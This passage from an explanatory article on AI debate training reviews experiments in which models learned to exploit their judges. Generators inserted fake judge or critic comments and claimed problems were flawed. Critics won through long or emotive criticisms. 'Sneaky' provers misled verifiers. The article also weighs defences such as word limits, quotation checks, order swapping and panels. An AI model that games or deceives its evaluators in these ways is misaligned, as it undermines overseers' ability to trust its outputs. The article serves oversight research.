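Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

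The table uses an invented example to show why this is more informative than the reward. 75 of the generator's 100 answers are correct throughout, and only the judge's verdicts change.

| Stage | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Generator's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| The generator exploits the judge | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
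| The critic exploits the judge | 30 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The coefficient falls no matter which debater is misleading the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, it declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

Without an opponent, the generator learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip steps and claim that problems were flawed. It also inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often repeating the generator's steps.

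With a critic present, the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the impersonation. The researchers don't know exactly how debate prevented this. The critic may make such a passage risky by drawing attention to the mathematics it hides.

Another experiment helps explain why exploits spread so quickly. Training on only a fifth of the problems made the generator worse at new mathematics problems, but its ability to win over the judge carried over comparatively well. This may be because the judge has the same weakness on every problem, while a mathematical technique may work on only a few. A model that can fool its judge on even a small number of questions might therefore learn a habit that it uses everywhere.

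### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer criticisms. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted reward when the critic went over. This kept the game balanced, although a critic with 150 words became more aggressive and sometimes still dominated.

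They conclude that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge by default. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error to the judge.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. But its reward was always higher when the judge rejected the solution, and late in training it rarely conceded. A critic instructed to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way. Some objections were sound, such as pointing out steps the generator had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

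Reward also overrode instructions to be dishonest. The researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. It did at first, but with training its accuracy returned to roughly its normal peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

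To see when longer debates help, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The coefficient fell most without a critic, less with one, and least when the generator could also answer the critic. This rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness, although both debaters had learned to bluff and to use emphatic formatting. With the standard judge, a rebuttal brought no benefit.

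Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. The DeepMind team checked for this by pairing each version of the generator with critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and vice versa. Both players improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycle. But a test that compares only neighbouring versions could miss a slow cycle.

### Why judge hacking grew in a similar experiment

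*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with those in a 2026 update on the forum LessWrong by Wells, Velja and colleagues, who trained a Qwen3 model in a similar debate game over mathematics problems. Their generator also became more accurate, but judge hacking increased. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with a solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer respond.

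Wells and colleagues blame the rules, because their critic always had the last word and earned nothing by admitting that a solution was correct. But the DeepMind critic had the same reward and also spoke last in the main experiment, so these rules alone can't explain the difference.

The DeepMind team points out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. The critic may therefore have had few real errors to report. A critic that reports only real errors can win at most 5% of debates if 95% of solutions are correct, and at most 30% if 70% are correct. To win more, it must persuade the judge to reject correct solutions, and it has more to gain from learning to do this when there are few real errors to report.

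Other differences between the studies may also have contributed. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, probably more than 500 words, while DeepMind's limit was 150 words. One of the Qwen critic's judges was also a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Rejection of correct solutions rose more slowly when the judge was as strong as the debaters. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and Wells and colleagues reported only one training run per condition, so it isn't clear which factor mattered most.

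The answers improved even though the judge got worse. This can happen because training still favours correct solutions if the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most of the correct solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. The judge's verdict on any single solution would be a poor guide to whether it was correct, however. If 75% of solutions were correct, more than 70% of those the judge rejected would be correct.

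### Does the critic have to adapt?

Training a critic alongside the generator is expensive and gives the critic time to learn to mislead. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, also published on LessWrong in 2026, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether a critic without that training would be good enough. They generated many candidate arguments and, without training any models, calculated what would happen if each player chose the ones the judge liked best.

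For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 50,000 model calls. A weaker Qwen model judged the results. If a player samples n of N candidates, with replacement, and keeps the best, the candidate ranked k-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite among 50 solutions has a 2% chance of appearing when the generator samples one solution and an 18% chance when it samples ten. Gould and colleagues could increase this selection pressure separately for the generator and the critic.

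On programming problems, more selection without a critic raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. With a critic, more selection improved accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing on programming, grid puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the generator reply helped with the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs.

These results come from only 28 questions, and the margins of error are wide enough that a stronger critic could still help modestly. One contributor reported in a follow-up comment on the post that extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over them. Averaging reduces the influence of any one unhelpful critique, whereas choosing the most damaging critique may favor bluffing.

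In preliminary runs, by contrast, the DeepMind team found that training with an outside model as a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic. They inferred that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. Both findings could be right, because a fixed critic may be enough while the generator is only choosing among its existing solutions, but over a long training run the generator can learn what that critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's method also treats each question separately, so it can't detect an exploit that a model learns on one question and repeats on others.

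A protocol with better theoretical guarantees still needs such tests. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### When the judge learns too

All of the trained debaters so far faced a judge that stayed the same during their training, which can limit even a critic that knows the truth. The DeepMind team trained a critic with an answer key while the solutions came from a fixed model. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when it was rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict.

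Retraining the judge might help with both problems. Kirchner and colleagues did this with a single speaker in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using grade-school mathematics. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A stronger model was rewarded for convincing the verifier, either with correct solutions as the "helpful" prover or with wrong ones as the "sneaky" prover. The researchers then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

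In this arrangement, a trick that succeeds in one round becomes training material for the next. The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the training also made solutions easier for people to evaluate. But people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes. They hadn't trained in the game, and the prover's tricks had improved with every round.

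The helpful prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, also remained less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by training separate models for correctness and checkability. One model learns to solve problems and then stays fixed, while a second, the translator, learns to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model can check them. Training was stable, and the solutions became easier to follow without becoming less accurate. However, the evidence that they are easier to check is qualitative, and the method has not yet been tested with people.

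Neither experiment is a debate, since no opponent tells the verifier what is wrong with a misleading solution. Kirchner and colleagues also needed known answers to retrain the verifier, and they list training with few or no such answers as future work. Retraining a debate judge on questions with known answers would raise the same transfer problem as training a person on them.

### What a frozen judge cannot show

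An experiment with a frozen judge measures how debaters adapt to one set of weaknesses in the judge. A course on fallacies would change those weaknesses. It might remove the judge's preference for long criticisms but leave her more willing to believe a false accusation of fallacy. Debaters would then learn different tactics from those in the DeepMind experiment, and its figures don't show whether the judge would be better or worse off.

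The DeepMind comparison between a standard and a weakened judge doesn't settle the matter either, because it limited how much the judge could reason, while training would teach a judge something new. If the judge keeps learning, its weaknesses change, and a tactic may stop working before debaters have perfected it. Prover-verifier games suggest that this can make a model judge more robust, but they don't show how long a person could resist the debaters' tactics after one course.

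*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* comes close to testing whether teaching a judge about fallacies protects it from debaters trained to win. The researchers trained GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Before that training, it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half of the time. Afterwards, it was more accurate and better calibrated on transcripts it hadn't seen. The researchers then froze this judge and trained their debaters against it. They didn't train a second set of debaters against the original judge, so nobody knows how much the judge's training protected it. The judge also learned by imitating human verdicts rather than by studying fallacies.

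### The missing experiment

A conclusive test would vary both the judges' training and the debaters' training. Some judges would take the course, and others would spend the same time on an unrelated lesson. Each group would then judge some debates between fixed debaters and some between debaters trained to win that group's verdicts. The following results are invented.

| | Fixed debaters | Debaters re-optimised against that group |
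|---|---|---|
| Untrained judges | 60% | 55% |
| Trained judges | 70% | 55% |

With fixed debaters, the course is worth ten points. Once the debaters adapt, it is worth nothing. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

(55 − 55) − (70 − 60) = −10 points.

An interaction of zero would mean the full benefit survived. The individual accuracies also matter, because if both re-optimised figures were 70%, the interaction would be the same, but better debaters would have made the course unnecessary instead of defeating it.

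To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

independent judgements in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For a rise from 60% to 70%, that is about 355. Detecting an interaction of ten points takes about 700 per cell, because the estimate contains the sampling error of four accuracies instead of two. If every person judged one debate, the whole trial would need about 2,800 people.

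The debaters would also need far more verdicts for training than people could supply. Researchers could train one model to imitate the trained judges and another to imitate the untrained ones, then train a separate set of debaters with each model as the judge. But the debaters might learn to exploit errors that only the models make, so new people from each group should judge the final debates, and the researchers should compare their verdicts with the models'. Showing each set of debates to the other group as well would reveal whether the debaters had adapted to the course or had become more persuasive in general.

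A crossed experiment with model judges would be cheaper and could come first, but it would still need several independent training runs for each kind of judge. Thousands of judgements about debaters from one run can measure precisely how that run turned out, but debaters in another run might learn different tactics. The DeepMind team's main comparison used three runs without a critic and four with one. Any estimate of uncertainty in the crossed experiment's result should reflect the number of runs as well as the number of judgements.

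## Debate rules and judging panels that protect the judge

A developer can change the judge's task instead of training her, so that her weaknesses do less harm. Some of the rules already described do this. Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to stop evasion. In later training experiments, a word limit kept critics from winning by length, and rebuttals helped a weakened judge. Other measures change the evidence, the order of the arguments, the steps the judge follows or the number of judges.

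### Letting software check the quotations

The debaters in Khan and colleagues' trial marked their quotations with tags. Software labelled each quotation as verified if it matched a passage in the story and unverified if it didn't, and the instructions told judges to trust only verified ones. Judges couldn't see the story, so without these labels they would have had to guess whether a debater had invented a line.

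A match proves only that the words are in the text. If a captain tells his crew that the engine is sound, and two pages later admits to the ship's doctor that he lied, a debater can quote the first statement and get a verified label. The judge will learn the truth only if the other debater quotes the admission. Honest debaters in that trial often failed to quote the decisive passage, and a quotation check can't correct that omission.

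A debater trained under this rule would presumably stop inventing quotations and get better at choosing misleading ones. The judge would still be better off, because an opponent can answer a misleading quotation with another verified quotation.

The check is easy to run when the dispute is about a text. In other fields, somebody has to build an equivalent. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for debates about mathematics and experimental data for debates about physics. For a question of medicine or policy, somebody would also have to decide which sources to accept, since a debater can quote a bad study word for word. The software that checks quotations could also compare what a debater attributes to its opponent with the transcript, which would have exposed the quotations that critics invented in the RLAIF experiments.

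### Swapping the speaking order

Speaking order mattered a great deal to Liu and colleagues' human judges and to the smallest model judges. A developer can have a model judge the same debate twice, once in each order, as Khan and colleagues did. To see why this helps, express the judge's leaning as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability it gives one answer divided by the probability it gives the other. Let s be its leaning towards debater A on the merits, and b the bonus it gives whoever speaks first. It reports s + b when A speaks first and s − b when A speaks second. The average is

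[(s + b) + (s − b)] / 2 = s,

so the bonus cancels out, provided that it is the same size in both orders.

Swapping the order of the arguments doesn't make the judge better at assessing their merits. Gemma-3-4B was 40.4 percentage points less accurate when the argument for the true statement came second, so its verdict must have changed with the order in at least 40.4% of the debates. A developer who accepted only verdicts that were the same in both orders would have had no verdict on those debates.

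The second reading doubles the compute a model judge needs. A human judge's second reading would be influenced by the first, but a developer can show one order to half of the human judges and the other order to the rest. Each judge may still favour the first speaker, but neither answer gains from this on average. This turns a systematic error into a random one, which does less harm in training.

Debaters who don't know their position would find it hard to adapt to swapping. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote each round at the same time, and each debater saw a transcript with its own arguments first, whatever order the judge saw. If debaters take turns, the second can reply to what the first has just written, and swapping the finished speeches doesn't remove that advantage.

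### Checklists and instructions to check

A checklist is meant to stop judges from overlooking something or trusting a first impression. Liu and colleagues suggested one for debate judges but did not test it, so nobody yet knows whether it makes them more accurate. A checklist with three questions about each side, at a minute per question, would also add 100 hours of judging to every thousand debates.

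How Liu and colleagues prepared their debates suggests how debaters might adapt to a checklist. Before any person saw a debate, an AI judge scored it on a rubric adapted from competitive debating, and both sides had to pass. If a debate failed, the researchers generated it again using the AI judge's feedback. All 64 manipulated debates therefore met the rubric's standard, including the 16 that relied on fallacies. The rubric was meant to screen out poor debates, not to detect manipulation, so this doesn't show that a checklist for judges would fail. But a debater in training would also get feedback and revise until it passed.

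If the judge has a list of questions to answer and one is whether each side answered the objections, a debater can satisfy it by writing something that merely looks like an answer. This is harder when the judge must find the passage that most damages the side she prefers, because she has to go back to the evidence herself.

Another problem is that a model judge may just repeat what the critic said. Telling the judge to check the critic's claims is meant to address this, but the evidence for such instructions is mixed. Elasky and colleagues' instructions to distrust the proposer led a judge to invent counterexamples. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about those experiments, recommends that developers check two things before using debate on a new kind of problem: whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge verifies the criticism or accepts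 it without checking.

The developer could test the judge by attaching false criticisms to correct programs and counting how often it rejects the programs. To keep the audit cheap, the developer could leave out the later rounds, since the critic's first message gave most of the benefit in those experiments.

A critic could adapt by making claims that are hard to check. A judge can work through a program on one small input, but may be unable to test a claim that the program will be too slow on large ones. If the judge ignores whatever it can't check, the critic gains nothing by making such claims, but true objections that can't be checked will fail too.

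### When more judges help

Suppose eleven judges each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least six of them are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the eleven judges. This comes to about 92%. The Condorcet jury theorem generalises the result: if independent judges are each right more than half of the time, the accuracy of their majority approaches 100% as the panel grows. If they are right less than half of the time, it approaches zero. Eleven judges who are each right 40% of the time have a correct majority only about 25% of the time.

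If the same trick fools all the judges in the same 30% of debates, and they are right in the rest, then each judge is right 70% of the time. The majority is also right 70% of the time, so the other ten judges don't improve accuracy. Most real panels would make some shared mistakes and some independent ones. If one trick fools every judge in 20% of debates, and the judges make independent mistakes in the rest, no panel can be right more than 80% of the time, however large it is.

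Voting could also make judge hacking harder. If a judge is wrong on 1% of questions and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 questions, it has a 63% chance of finding one that she gets wrong in its favour. Three judges with independent errors of the same size, ε = 0.01, produce a wrong majority on only

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 0.03%

of questions. The debater's chance falls to about 3%, or to 26% if it can choose from 1,000 questions. If all three judges are wrong about the same questions, it stays at 63%. Training debaters against a panel therefore rewards them for finding errors that most of its members share.

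### Panels of people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of people and of models. To form the human panels, the researchers took people from three of their experiments who had judged the same debate separately, and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three.

The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. The researchers also tried confidence-weighted voting, in which each judge's vote counts in proportion to her confidence. If two judges choose one answer with a confidence of 40 each and a third chooses the other with 90, the third judge's answer wins by 90 to 80. Accuracy under this rule rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any arrangement with human judges, but simple voting was right in only two fewer of the 72 groups.

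Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. The 216 people in these groups became 13 percentage points more accurate as individuals, and with voting the gain was 19 points. As the jury theorem predicts, voting tends to lower accuracy when people are right less than half the time and raise it when they are right more often. Across the three experiments, 48.5% of individual judges were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. After the debate, the simple vote was about four points more accurate than a typical single judge, and the weighted vote about seven points. With 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points, so these advantages could be due to chance.

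The groups were less accurate when most members started with a false general belief about the topic. The majority in these groups was right 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% in groups where most members had started with the correct belief.

In one of these three experiments, small groups of judges then discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

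### Panels of models

For the model panels, the researchers gave some judges a correct general belief in their instructions and gave others a false one. The correct belief had the majority on half of the panels and the false one on the other half, which is why most of the figures in the table are close to 50%. The figures in the first row are for the panel's verdict, and those in the other rows are for the judges' individual answers.

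| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies, free to disagree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges based on various models, free to disagree | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy by about five points. Panels failed to agree in 4.1% of cases, and the researchers counted those cases as wrong. Much of the drop may therefore be due to deadlock rather than to judges persuading each other of something false.

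Discussion raised the accuracy of the diverse seven-judge panels by six points. In panels of seven copies of the same judge, minority judges given the correct belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges given the false belief moved to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In the diverse panels, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%.

It isn't clear whether the diverse panels did better because their members came from five models or because the researchers gave each member an invented identity, with a religion, a political affiliation and other traits. The diverse panels were also more accurate before the debate, and gained only three points by the end. The researchers didn't test voting with diverse panels. When the judges were copies of a single model, a simple majority vote was three to four points more accurate after the debate than before, which could be chance,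 and increasing the panel from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran a much larger test in *SLMJURY* and found almost no benefit from voting. They had 16 small models judge whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct, and formed every three-model jury from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Each figure covers 64,824 judgements and has a standard error of about 0.12 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

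Three independent judges as accurate as Phi-4 would have had a correct majority about 97% of the time. The models must therefore have made many of the same mistakes, although errors in the answer key could produce the same result. Laddha and colleagues also had judges criticise one another's verdicts over several rounds, which lowered accuracy in every set-up they tried. Their judges saw a reference answer and read no arguments from opposing debaters, so the results are better evidence of how similar models' errors are than of how well a jury would judge a debate.

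A panel of three judges costs three times as much as a single judge, so a developer would do better to look for judges who make different mistakes than to add more of the same kind. She can measure how much their mistakes overlap by counting how often two judges are both wrong on questions with known answers. If each judge is wrong in 30% of debates, both would be wrong in 9% if their errors were independent, and in 30% if they shared every error. She would have to measure the overlap again after training the debaters, because training rewards them for exploiting errors the judges share.

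### Acting only on confident verdicts

A developer can also ignore verdicts the judge is unsure about. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that human verdicts after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of verdicts, or about 60, were that confident. With so few verdicts, the margin of error on the 75.0% figure is around 11 points. Khan and colleagues' judges had done much better on this test, and a developer could have kept most of their verdicts.

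These figures imply that the remaining 72.4% of verdicts were right only about 56% of the time. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer could disregard such a verdict. A developer could discard these debates during training, but the model would then get feedback only on questions that judges find easy.

The developer could instead send the uncertain cases to experts. Out of 1,000 debates, the judges would decide 276 and get 207 right. If experts were right 95% of the time on the other 724, overall accuracy would be about 89%. Sending the experts 724 debates chosen at random would give about 86%. Using the judges' confidence to choose the debates would therefore add about four percentage points, but the experts would still have to decide nearly three quarters of them.

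Confidence is a less reliable sign of accuracy with model judges. When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false general belief, it was less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Gemma-3-4B's reported confidence was above 93 in every condition, even when most of its verdicts were wrong. A developer who kept only these models' confident verdicts could lower the accuracy of the results.

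Debaters could adapt to a confidence rule in two ways. They could learn to make judges feel certain, as consultants did when they raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. A dishonest debater that expects to lose could also try to confuse the judge so that the debate is discarded. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a discarded debate scores 0. A dishonest debater that wins 20% of clear debates averages −0.6. If it can make the judge unsure 90% of the time and still wins 20% of the rest, its average rises to −0.06.

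To remove this incentive, the developer has to give uncertain debates a result eventually. Experts could review a random tenth of them, and the developer could multiply the rewards from those reviews by ten. Debaters would receive the same average reward as if experts had reviewed every uncertain debate, although individual rewards would vary more and training would be less stable. Debaters would then benefit from confusing the judge only if they also confused the experts.
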